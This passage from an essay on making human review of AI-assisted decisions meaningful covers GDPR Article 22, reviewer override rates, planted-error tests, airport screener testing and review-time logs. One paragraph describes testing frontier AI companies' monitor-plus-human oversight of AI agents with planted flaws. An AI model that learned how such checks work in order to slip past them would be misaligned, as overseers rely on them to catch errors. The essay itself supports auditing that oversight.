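European data protection authorities, like the ICO in Britain, say that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person approves it only as a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 comes closer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act to requiring that a person really examine the decision. But someone usually has to suspect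 a problem and complain, and Article 22 doesn't protect a company that buys a badly reviewed contract.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi says in *The Digital Omnibus* that a later draft from the member states no longer contains that change. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the AI and data protection proposals had diverged sharply and that only the AI part had a provisional deal. Even if Article 22 stays unchanged, a bank that makes ten times as many AI-assisted decisions can comply on paper by adding reviewers who agree with the system.

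### Planted errors and review logs

Regulators could ask for the results of review instead of descriptions of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes much the same measures as Kasneci and Kasneci, including how often reviewers override the machine. A reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is probably not reviewing. If 2% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, a thousand drafts should produce about 12 corrections, so zero would be strong evidence of inadequate review. A reviewer who catches only 10% would still have about a 13% chance of making no corrections, so a low override rate needs a follow-up test with planted errors.

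*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar test for companies that develop AI, where AI monitors already do most of the checking. The test would count the planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. That is the right number for clients and patients, who are harmed by an error no matter which check should have caught it. The test would also measure the time from an AI agent's action to the first warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a fix.

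American airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, screening machines project images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags, and managers check each screener's results every month. Screeners who fall below a target that the government keeps secret have to take more training. The images are also meant to keep screeners alert to threats they rarely see.

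The program had two weaknesses that a professional firm could easily repeat. GAO found that airports weren't sending all their results to the national database, partly because of software problems, so headquarters had incomplete data. And in 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered equipment and procedures as well as screeners' ability to spot threats, but they suggest that people can practice on familiar test images and still miss a well-hidden real threat.

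Logged review time is easier to collect, and it would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second denials immediately. It can show that a review was impossibly fast, but not that a slow one was careful, since a reviewer can leave a document open during lunch. If a firm rewards long reviews, reviewers will log more time whether or not they read more carefully. The log is more useful for choosing which reviewers to test than for proving that a review was careful.

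Planted errors have a large advantage when AI multiplies output. Full review takes more work with every additional draft, but about 92 planted errors are enough to estimate a team's catch rate whether it reviews a thousand drafts or a hundred thousand. They add about 9% to the work in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

Firms shouldn't write the only test they have to pass, because they could plant errors that a spelling checker would find. An insurer or licensing board could supply the faulty documents, keep them secret and change them often. Using an invented client avoids most confidentiality problems. It is harder to get a fake file into the ordinary queue without the reviewer recognizing it, and a firm could still pass by warning its staff when the test is coming.
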